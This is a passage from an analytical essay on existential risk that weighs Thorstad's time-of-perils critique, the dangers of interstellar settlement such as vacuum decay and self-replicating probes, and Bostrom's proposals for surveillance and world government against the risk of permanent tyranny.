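The table's most favourable case is so valuable that even a small chance of it matters. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that otherwise the risk is 20 per cent in every century, for ever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to last.

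In the discussion of the 2022 essay, Thorstad answered that the probability might be far below 1 per cent. It is unusual for a quantity to rise sharply, fall almost to zero and stay there for ever, and he suggested that most people would give this less than one chance in a million without a specific argument for it. The future would also be much less valuable if the risk fell but flared up again every so often.

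Another participant thought it was much too confident to put the chance of a time of perils as low as one in 100,000, and offered to bet $2,000 to $1 that Thorstad would come to think it more likely than not within ten years. The same participant argued that in ordinary life a risk of death as high as one in four rarely lasts through many periods, because a serious infection or a game of Russian roulette ends in either death or survival. Somebody else replied that if large changes in risk are rare, the best guess is that the present level will persist.

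These comparisons are too loose to support odds of a million to one in either direction. Technology also differs from an arbitrary quantity in that there may be a limit to what anyone can discover. If so, the part of the risk that comes from new discoveries should eventually disappear. This is a good reason to expect the overall risk to level off, though not necessarily at a low level.

### What surviving would reveal

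A further objection is that our forecast of the risk can fall over time even if the risk is constant in every possible world. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent in every century or 0.1 per cent in every century. The average for the first century is about 10 per cent. A civilisation has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries in a dangerous world, compared with 99 per cent in a safe one. A civilisation that survived that long would therefore probably be in a safe world, and the average risk for the next century would be about 2 per cent, even if nobody had done anything to reduce the danger.

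This greatly lengthens the expected future. A constant risk of 10 per cent would give nine centuries, whereas the mixture gives about 500 centuries, the average of four and 999.

Removing this century's risk still gains only one century on average, because it gains one century in dangerous and safe worlds alike. Multiplying the 10 per cent average risk by the roughly 500 centuries that survivors can expect gives a gain of about 50 centuries, but this is wrong because most of the risk is in the dangerous worlds and nearly all of the long future is in the safe ones. One contributor to the discussion made the more general point that work to reduce risk is valuable mainly in worlds that are vulnerable for a time and then become safe.

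### A much better future

Thorstad's challenge is weaker if the value of a century could rise suddenly. Another reader noted that humanity uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, and suggested that a century might eventually be worth at least a billion times as much as the present one. If value reached that level after five centuries and stayed there, removing this century's risk would be worth more than 300 million present centuries, even if the risk remained at 20 per cent in every later century. Thorstad had tested steadier kinds of growth, and acknowledged that he had not considered growth that rises sharply and then levels off.

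Whether value could rise so much is very uncertain. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad warns against equating wealth with welfare, since someone a million times richer is not a million times better off. A billionfold rise would probably require vastly more people, or beings whose lives were far better than ours. Still, the example shows that his argument depends not only on risk staying high but also on value growing fairly slowly.

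Thorstad has since broadened his criticism. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common mistakes puts the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

Catastrophes still matter. Thorstad's model concerns extinction, and most events that meet Bostrom's definition of devastation would leave billions of survivors. Preventing a 1 per cent chance of 1.2 billion deaths saves an expected 12 million lives, however long humanity lasts. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

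### What to work on

If technology favours destruction only for a time, the priority is to get through the transition. If the advantage lasts, defeating one threat gains little, and the priority is coordination that can hold for as long as the weapons exist.

The table compares three imaginary projects, again counting every century as equally valuable. In the first column, the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever unless somebody lowers it. In the second, it is 20 per cent for two centuries and then zero, and civilisation lasts another 10,000 centuries.

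| Project | Centuries gained if the danger lasts | Centuries gained if it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove all of this century's risk | 1 | 1,600 |
| Halve the risk for ever, starting in two centuries | 3 | 0 |
| Cut the risk to 0.01% for ever, starting in two centuries | 6,400 | 0 |

If the danger lasts, a modest but permanent reduction in risk is better than eliminating the risk for this century alone, though neither achieves much. Only permanently reducing the risk to almost zero brings a large gain. If the danger ends by itself, getting through this century is worth a great deal, but institutions that start work in two centuries will be too late to help.

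The same difference affects the value of delay. Bostrom notes that postponing a dangerous invention by even a month could matter if the invention creates a substantial risk every month until defences are ready. If no defence will ever exist, a month's delay only postpones the danger by about a month, unless people use the time to build institutions that can control the weapon.

Those institutions would have to be extraordinarily durable. If they had a 5 per cent chance of failing each century, and any failure led to extinction, humanity could expect to survive only 19 more centuries. Matching the last row of the table would require the chance of a fatal failure to be no more than one in 10,000 per century. No state or religion has lasted long enough to show that people can build anything so reliable. Surviving a permanent vulnerability would therefore require either a kind of institution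 that has never existed or a way to prevent one failure from reaching everybody.

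## Would spreading to other stars make civilisation safe?

The usual proposal for keeping one disaster from reaching everybody is to settle other worlds. Suppose ten settlements each have a 10 per cent chance of dying out in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out in that century is one in ten billion. As long as at least one settlement survives, its people can resettle the empty worlds.

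Settlement protects best against disasters that stay local. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) sorts dangers by how far they can reach. Asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and runaway warming ruin one planet's surface or atmosphere, so a self-sufficient colony elsewhere would survive. An exploding star could affect several planetary systems, so surviving one would require settlements much further apart.

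This protection will not be available soon. Stone points out that almost none of the disasters limited to one planet would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate of at least a century to build a Martian colony that could feed a million people, and a colony that still needed supplies from Earth would die with it.

The calculation also fails if the settlements' fates are linked. In his book *The Precipice*, quoted in the essay *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Toby Ord writes that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. He thinks a few dangers, such as hostile artificial intelligence and the collapse of the vacuum, would probably reach every planet if they reached one. The essay casts doubt on this for AI, which could spread by signal only if there were a receiver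 as well as a sender.

### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

Stone, a doctoral researcher, uses the term "galactic existential risk" for an event that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. The main candidates are self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay.

A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onwards. After 37 doublings, one probe would become more than 100 billion, about one for every star in a modest galaxy. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross imagined a hostile civilisation that programs a single probe to multiply and attack every planet with signs of technology. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone, doubts that this would end a civilisation that had already spread. Such a civilisation could watch for probes and destroy them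 while they were few, unlike the victims in Stross's scenario, who are attacked before they have advanced technology.

Strange matter, the substance in Bostrom's strangelet example, might also scatter fragments that convert other planets. Stone thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably contain it. Collisions between neutron stars may release it naturally, yet the sky is still full of ordinary stars, which is some evidence that it doesn't spread easily.

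Stone gives rough guesses for each danger:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |

If these guesses are independent, the chance that at least one danger is both real and deadly enough is 1 − 0.25 × 0.84 × 0.5, or about 90 per cent. Most of that comes from the machines and vacuum decay. Finnveden objects that the 50 per cent for vacuum decay is only the chance that it can happen, not the chance that anyone could cause it. If the machines and vacuum decay each had a 10 per cent chance of being both real and deadly enough, the total would fall to about 32 per cent.

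### Could anyone make the vacuum decay?

According to modern physics, even empty space contains fields. One of them, the Higgs field, gives many particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares its present value to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If there is a lower valley beyond the next hill, the present state is a "false vacuum", which is stable against small pushes but could eventually change to the lower state.

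The change would start in a tiny bubble. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay, compares this to a newly opened fizzy drink. Forming a bubble's surface takes energy and filling its volume with gas releases energy, so small bubbles dissolve while larger ones grow. A large enough bubble of the lower-energy vacuum would expand at nearly the speed of light. Inside it, the laws of physics would be so different that chemistry as we know it would be impossible.

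Vacuum decay is extremely unlikely to happen by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports a calculation that made the expected wait 10,000 times shorter, though still immensely long. The important question for a spreading civilisation is whether somebody could trigger it.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, contacted 105 specialists, and the 20 who answered gave, on average, a 45.6 per cent chance that the present vacuum can decay. Given the best measurements, the standard theory of particle physics predicts that it can, but only if the theory still holds at energies far beyond those reached in any experiment. On the blog Backreaction (2017), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder called that assumption unfounded.

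The specialists came somewhat closer to agreement on whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay, assuming decay is possible. Eleven of the 20 said there was no chance, but five put it at 90 per cent or more. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, but those five answers, plus the single answers of 50 and 10 per cent it also describes, would bring the average to at least 25.5. Neither average reflects the split between those who think it impossible and those who think it nearly certain.

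Some of the eleven argued that the early universe was so hot, and so many natural experiments have occurred since, that decay would have happened already. The five argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. The first argument holds only if natural events would already have produced the conditions that trigger decay. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) calculates that decay would require about 1,000 Higgs particles overlapping in a particular state. Collisions between a few particles almost never produce that state, however energetic they are.

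Cosmic rays strike the Earth with about 50 times the collision energy of the largest particle accelerator, and Strumia's result explains why even much more violent collisions elsewhere would be harmless. This is reassuring about accidents, but it also means that the harmlessness of such collisions is little evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately arranged many particles at once. *Destroying the universe* says that this would take less than a kilojoule of energy, and that the difficulty is arranging the particles, which is probably beyond even a galactic civilisation.

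That author puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25 per cent, combining 10 per cent for the Higgs field with 16 per cent for poorly understood effects of quantum gravity. Multiplying the survey's averages gives 9 or 12 per cent, depending on which average one uses for the second question. All of these numbers are estimates of what undiscovered physics might allow, and none rests on a known method. They could fall to zero if a better theory showed that the vacuum is stable.

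### A hundred billion chances

If a catastrophe of this kind can be triggered, every independent settlement is another place where someone might trigger it. Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion (10^11) settled systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion (10^-12) chance of starting such a catastrophe in any year. A single system with that risk would have an even chance of lasting about 690 billion years. But the whole galaxy would face 10^11 × 10^-12 = 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, or about a 10 per cent annual chance of at least one. One would be more likely than not within seven years, and about 99 per cent likely within 50.

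The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so people on the far side could live for tens of thousands of years after somebody made their destruction inevitable.

In a comment on Stone's essay, Ord gives a simple model in which settling more planets first lowers the risk and then raises it. Each planet's civilisation has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all civilisations. Survivors resettle any planet that fails, unless every planet fails in the same century.

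| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys all | Total risk per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | about 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

The safest number of planets is six. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Each new planet makes simultaneous failure ten times less likely, so the benefit of adding another shrinks quickly, while the shared risk keeps growing in proportion to the number of planets.

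Ord suspects that the danger depends more on the number of independently governed star systems than on the number of people. Doubling a well-run system's population doesn't necessarily double the danger, because its government can restrain even the most reckless citizen, but nobody can restrain the most reckless system in a galaxy with no common government.

The calculation assumes that each system has a real chance of causing the catastrophe, but the physics may not allow it. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at all, 100 billion settlements could bring the risk from it close to 10 per cent, but no higher.

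Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy. Accidents would also count, so the argument doesn't require malice. The total risk could stay small if every settlement were safe enough, but for the galaxy to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, each of 100 billion settlements would have to keep its risk below about 7 in 10^21 a year.

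### Rules that leave with the settlers

No signal can travel faster than light. A question sent from Earth to the nearest star system would take more than eight years to get an answer, and one sent to a settlement 10,000 light years away would take at least 20,000. A bubble of vacuum decay would expand at almost the speed of light, so news of it would arrive barely before the bubble did. Emergency help and threats of punishment would be useless, so each settlement would need some local means of preventing the catastrophe.

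Stone concludes that rules would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers do. The enforcement system would have to be impossible to evade or overthrow. It would need complete knowledge of how a galactic catastrophe could happen, and the ability to detect and stop any activity that might lead to one. It would also have to find emerging alien civilisations and bring them into the arrangement. Stone remarks that part of this list basically describes God, and admits that the proposal sounds authoritarian, but still calls for a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved the problem.

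A less perfect system would still help greatly. In the example of 100 billion settlements, local monitors that stopped all but one in a million attempts would cut the yearly risk from 10 per cent to one in ten million. The galaxy would then have an even chance of lasting about seven million years, far longer than any human institution has lasted but short compared with the billions of years for which stars will shine. If all the monitors had the same flaw, the risk could be much higher.

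The first departure might not be irreversible. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 1,000 years to reach a star ten light years away. A ship that left 500 years later at 10 per cent of the speed of light would arrive 400 years before the first. Stone therefore thinks later missions could probably catch early settlers and invite them into a common system. That becomes harder once the settlers can defend themselves or have sent out fast ships of their own.

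### Would the settlements fight?

Colonies might also fight ordinary wars with one another. In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, the philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile Torres) argued that settlers would diverge into many species with different bodies, cultures and religions. With no common authority, they would fear their neighbours and often fight. Torres concluded that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

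In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković replies that human aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who no longer evolve in that way should leave it behind. This is optimistic, because the earlier first-strike example needed only fear and an advantage in moving first, and intelligent machines could have both. Ćirković accepts that different goals and ideologies could cause conflict, but thinks Torres has to show that they would usually lead to war.

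Ćirković's point about distance is stronger. Signals within the Solar System take minutes or hours, and messages between neighbouring stars would take years or decades, which he compares to communication in ancient empires. Only settlements thousands of light years apart would be as isolated as Torres's argument requires, so the argument gives little reason to avoid Mars. Ćirković adds that humanity could become just as diverse on Earth, where enemies can reach each other much more easily. If diversity is the danger, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth too, a conclusion Ćirković finds repugnant.

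He also expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage. An invading fleet would arrive with few supplies after a long journey, the defenders could destroy whatever it had come to take, and billions of other stars would be undefended. The AI researcher Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he explains that invaders must carry the fuel they need to slow down at their destination. To stop from half the speed of light, a ship whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light would need 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived.

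A projectile meant to destroy its target doesn't have to stop, but Finnveden answers that the target can move. An attacker ten light years away sees where a space station was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to get there. If the station had changed its speed by one metre per second when the light left it, it would be about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it by the time the beam arrived. A planet can't dodge like this, so the defence works better for people who live in scattered, movable habitats.

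The essay *Colder Wars* argues instead that mutual deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes would be almost certain. That seems most plausible when a rival has one home planet. A civilisation spread over many stars could lose some and retaliate from the others, much as a country that has lost its cities can retaliate from submarines. Stone originally thought attackers would always win in the end, but by 2026 expected physics to favour defenders.

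Defence against invaders does little to protect a civilisation if somebody can start a destructive process that spreads by itself. Ćirković dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy because pulling its stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. But an attacker using self-replicating machines or vacuum decay would not have to supply the energy for the destruction.

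He also uses an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one, traditionally about one in 100 million a year. He considers the risk of vacuum decay far too low to worry about. The test is sensible for a single civilisation deciding whether to run an experiment, but if 100 billion settlements each accepted a risk just below the limit, they could expect nearly 1,000 catastrophes a year.

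### Living in a vulnerable universe

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog named Stone's worry the "vulnerable universe hypothesis". It extends Bostrom's idea from one planet to many: if galactic catastrophes are possible and civilisation spreads into many independent societies, one of them will eventually cause such a catastrophe. In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone puts the chance that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

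The follow-up examines ways to prevent the catastrophe without giving up on settling other stars. The danger requires actors who are powerful, numerous and free to develop different aims, so removing any one of these features would greatly reduce it. If triggering vacuum decay takes the output of a star or more, a limit on how much energy each society controls could keep each one too weak to do it. But whoever enforced the limit would be powerful enough to cause the disaster or become a tyrant. If societies enforced it on each other, a few could still pool their resources in secret.

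Another approach would be to make the settlements alike. If the same well-designed AI governed every system, the risks would no longer be independent, and 100 billion systems might be almost as safe as one, though they could also all fail in the same way. Stone hopes that advanced civilisations might agree about morality without enforcement, or at least agree not to risk destroying everything. But nearly universal agreement would not be enough, since one exception in a billion would leave 100 dangerous systems out of 100 billion.

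People could also use distant stars without founding independent societies there. Ord suggests settlements with no people, settlements with only simple technology, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. Machines could still collect energy and materials. These options would give up some of the freedom that makes settlement attractive, but perhaps little of the wellbeing.

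Settlers who kept moving fast enough might escape a catastrophe elsewhere. The universe is expanding, so neither light nor a bubble of decaying vacuum from one galaxy will ever reach galaxies that are far enough away. *Destroying the universe* models settlers spreading outwards while bubbles start behind them. If both travel at the speed of light, the bubbles never catch the settlers at the frontier. But if each settled galaxy took a million years to trigger decay, the settlers would have to travel at more than about 99.99 per cent of the speed of light to stay out of reach. At slower speeds, almost nobody would survive a large number of such events. Expansion gives no protection within a single galaxy, because gravity holds the stars together.

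Staying at home has risks too. Ćirković argues that if humanity does not expand, another intelligent species probably will, and it might find Earth an easy target. Stone agrees that aliens would be dangerous, because humans could not control their actions and a bubble they started could already be on its way. Nobody has seen one, but that is weak evidence of safety because a bubble would give almost no warning.

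Finnveden thinks people will probably solve the problem before it becomes urgent, because interstellar settlement is slow and difficult and very capable AI is likely to come first. That AI could help people design safeguards and travel with the settlers to enforce them. Stone largely agrees, but worries that AI might speed up spaceflight more than it improves human judgement, and that somebody might launch ships in haste.

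Waiting to settle other stars loses little if Earth is safe, since 1,000 years is only a millionth of a billion-year future. But if Earth's own risk were 10 per cent a century, humanity would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving that delay on one planet. A few self-sufficient settlements within the Solar System would make waiting safer. In Ord's model, six planets provide all the useful protection. Messages between worlds orbiting the same star take hours at most, so the settlers could still govern together.

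## Could surveillance and world government protect a vulnerable world, and at what price?

If a civilisation cannot escape its most dangerous inventions or defend against them, it has to keep people from using them. Bostrom considers four ways to do this: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals closely enough that almost nobody could carry out an attack, and governing the world well enough to settle the gravest disputes between states. He thinks the first two would give only partial protection, and that general protection would require both policing and global governance.

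### Why restricting research and changing motives fall short

Bostrom counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so stopping all technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and would be ruinous if it were possible.

Giving up particular lines of research is more practical. Bostrom's example is laser enrichment of uranium, which could let states make bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. The benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear power, but he thinks the world would be better off if enrichment became harder. Such restraint works only if people can tell in advance which research is dangerous and every country holds back.

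Attempts to keep dangerous discoveries secret have a poor record. Since 1951, American defence agencies have been able to block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but the rule does not apply to inventors who never seek one. Scientists' public argument over whether to publish certain avian flu results probably drew more attention to them. A journal can reject a dangerous paper, but its author can still post it online. Bostrom adds that this record may be misleading, because nobody would hear about a discovery that scientists had successfully hidden.

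Changing motives is least promising against small groups. If one person could devastate the world, persuading all but one potential attacker would not be enough, which is partly why Bostrom expects little from halving their number. Persuasion is more promising with states because there are few of them. Reconciling two hostile governments is hard, but easier than changing the mind of almost every potential mass murderer. Greater general goodwill could also help indirectly by increasing support for international institutions.

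More familiar precautions also have gaps. Governments can restrict access to plutonium, but not to the glass, metal and batteries that would be enough to make a bomb in the easy nukes scenario. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. One laboratory's caution achieves little if a less careful one then runs the same experiment.

### Which danger needs which remedy

The table shows what policing and global governance could do about each of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. He says little about how they apply to type 0, so the last row is an inference from his definition.

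| Vulnerability | Closer policing of individuals | Global governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1: small groups can cause mass destruction | Essential | Necessary if any state would fail to police its own people |
| Type 2a: powerful states have a reason to attack | Little direct help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type 2b: many small harms add up to disaster | Ordinary law enforcement is usually enough | Necessary if some states would leave the sacrifice to others |
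| Type 0: a new technology has a hidden, disastrous flaw | Little help | Useful only if somebody suspects the flaw in time |

Policing could make wars between states worse. The bloodiest wars in history depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might help inspectors verify arms treaties, but Bostrom thinks it could just as plausibly make states more dangerous to each other. An effective global authority could forbid a first strike, order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. It might keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheated.

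Slow, cumulative harms do not require such close surveillance. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so governments can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

A Type 1 vulnerability can require both surveillance and world government. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, any country that failed to stop its residents from releasing one would endanger all the others, even if it were free, prosperous and otherwise well run. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. A country whose constitution protects privacy would have to amend it or face pressure from all the others.

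The authority applying this pressure would not have to be democratic or even international. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation. Many people who would accept a world parliament would object to giving one superpower that role.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. It is named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing with their hands and what objects are nearby.

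If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off their tags only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. In one variation, the system first shows an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forwards it to the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigating.

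Bostrom calculated that if the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. This is still roughly true. Covering about 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion a year, or about 0.96 per cent of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. The United States has spent about twice that share of its economy on fire safety. But in a country with an output of $1,000 per person, the system would cost 14 per cent of output, so richer countries would have to pay for much of it.

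The $140 is what Bostrom imagines the technology might come to cost, not an estimate of its cost now. He suggests the system could even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons, though this depends on the system working as intended.

False alarms might be manageable. Suppose the software wrongly flags each person once every ten years, and an officer needs five minutes to check each case. That would produce about 2.2 million false alarms a day, which 23,000 officers could handle in eight-hour shifts. Missed attacks would be much harder to manage. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, about 80 would succeed. If a single success could devastate civilisation, stopping 99.99 per cent would still leave a 55 per cent chance of disaster. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the police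 would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

The cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens, so the system could read private messages without breaking encryption. Interpreting the footage would be harder, because an officer who could recognise somebody assembling a known type of bomb might not recognise a dangerous experiment that nobody had done before.

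Governments might also imprison people before they did anything wrong. In the easy nukes scenario, Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He mentions milder versions, such as requiring only people on a watch list to wear tags, or barring people under slight suspicion from using dangerous equipment. These would be far less oppressive, but they would not protect against an attacker nobody suspected.

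### Why waiting may be too late

Bostrom argues that building such a system would take years, while the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. Protection against attacks by small groups might therefore have to be in place before anyone had identified the threat. This is his main reply to people who accept that it could become necessary but would prefer to wait for a clear threat.

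International agreements are also slow. Governments must first accept that they need one, then negotiate terms and set up institutions to carry them out. Some countries may change their minds before the last one agrees. Time may even run out before negotiations begin, if people deny the danger until it is too late or if officials cannot explain it without teaching people how to cause it.

Bostrom's main historical example is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that they might be annihilated, and countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arsenals, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. An optimist could answer that the risk was not high enough, and that a worse threat would make governments cooperate. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to rely on this for humanity's survival, because a more dangerous technology might also give states stronger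 reasons to cheat.

Recent diplomacy is not much faster. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. This is good evidence that arms negotiations can be slow, but weaker evidence of how governments would respond to an immediate threat to civilisation. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying gases shows that governments can sometimes solve a global problem.

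One compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance but leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create some of the same danger, because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. He argues that building it carefully in calm times might still reduce the overall risk of tyranny, if it kept a frightened government from hastily building its own in a crisis. That is possible, but the frightened government might instead take over the existing system.

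The timing argument supports any protection that people can prepare in advance, not only surveillance. Clean indoor air and stocks of protective masks could also be ready in time, and they would be far less useful to a dictator. The case for surveillance is stronger when there is no realistic way to protect people from a weapon once someone has used it, as with a cheap nuclear bomb.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

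The most serious objection is that a government able to stop every attack could also stop every revolt. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". In his view, the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Several countries that did little about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while some that took drastic measures against it suffered famine.

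Past totalitarian governments were often short-lived, and Caplan thinks rival countries were part of the reason. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argued that the key to a long-lived regime is finding successors who will keep it going. A totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind its rivals, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders isolated.

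*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists outside enemies, internal resistance and the death of leaders as things that have ended totalitarian regimes. Allied armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years, and the Khmer Rouge lost power after four. A world government would have no outside enemies, and the Panopticon would make it very difficult to organise resistance. Advanced AI could solve the problem of succession by pursuing a dead ruler's goals indefinitely.

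The review puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. This is not directly comparable with Caplan's 5 per cent, because the two define the event differently and Caplan's estimate covers a thousand years. Spread evenly over that time, his figure is about 0.5 per cent a century. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

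These overall estimates do not show how much a world government would add to the danger. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy addresses that narrower question, putting the chance that an established world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at "far less than 50%". Even a 10 per cent chance would fit that description and still be a very serious risk.

Whether a world government is worth creating depends on values as well as probabilities. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 2 but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.5 per cent to 3. Because the first risk would fall by 8 percentage points and the second would rise by 2.5, creating it would be a mistake for anyone who thought permanent tyranny more than 3.2 times as bad as devastation. Many people would think so, because most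 of humanity could survive devastation and rebuild, while a permanent tyranny would never end. The case for a world government would be much stronger if the threat were extinction.

Bostrom accepts that these dangers are serious. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because nobody could try an alternative elsewhere and show that it worked better. He also lists possible benefits besides preventing devastation, including fewer wars, less crime and more help for the world's poor. He doesn't say whether the advantages outweigh the dangers. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

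### Would a world state be the most dangerous user?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, because many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world government that killed the same share of humanity would cause about two billion deaths, well above Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

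Tabarrok argues that a world state could do its job only by staying in power, so it would have a reason to crush opposition and to unite the public by blaming some group for its failures. He also expects it to suppress harmless inventions, because economic change creates new groups that demand influence, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe. It would develop the most dangerous weapons itself to deter rebels, and might then use nuclear weapons in a civil war instead of an international one.

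Tabarrok doubts that a world state would use its power well, even without a dictator. Most countries could stop subsidising wasteful farming and fossil fuels, but they continue because the subsidies greatly benefit small groups and cost everyone else only a little. A larger state could spread that cost among even more people. The Cato Institute adds that voters would find a world government harder to understand, and that people harmed by its policies would have nowhere to move.

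Bostrom considers a similar possibility, that rulers might kill much of their own population to stay in power, but he gives a reason to think the technology would make this less likely. If an AI police force could prevent any revolt, a ruler would not need mass killing. Automation might also make society so rich that the ruler could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. This is a fair argument about massacres, but it doesn't make permanent tyranny less likely, since a ruler who is safe from revolt may never have to give up power.

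States have killed far more people than terrorists partly because only states had armies and nuclear weapons. A type 1 vulnerability would give similar power to thousands of individuals, and past death tolls do not show whether states or individuals would then be more dangerous. Tabarrok's evidence is much stronger as a warning about what a world state might do than as an argument that the world would be safer without one.

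He also argues that better defences, not just universal surveillance, could protect against an engineered pathogen. Bostrom could agree, because his argument concerns a weapon that would devastate the world despite whatever defences it had. They disagree about how likely it is that such a weapon exists and that no defence will be ready in time.

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, published by IEET, the sociologist James Hughes argues that critics of government in general notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm people suffer when government is weak or absent, as in Somalia. This is a good reason to want states but a weaker reason to want a single world state, because without one there would still be about 200 national governments.

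### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson, who objected to Ladish's prediction of extinction, also doubts that stronger governance is the right response to Bostrom's hypothesis. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of governance but assumes that people already understand its disadvantages. Hanson thinks an analysis of the distant future should look just as hard for new disadvantages.

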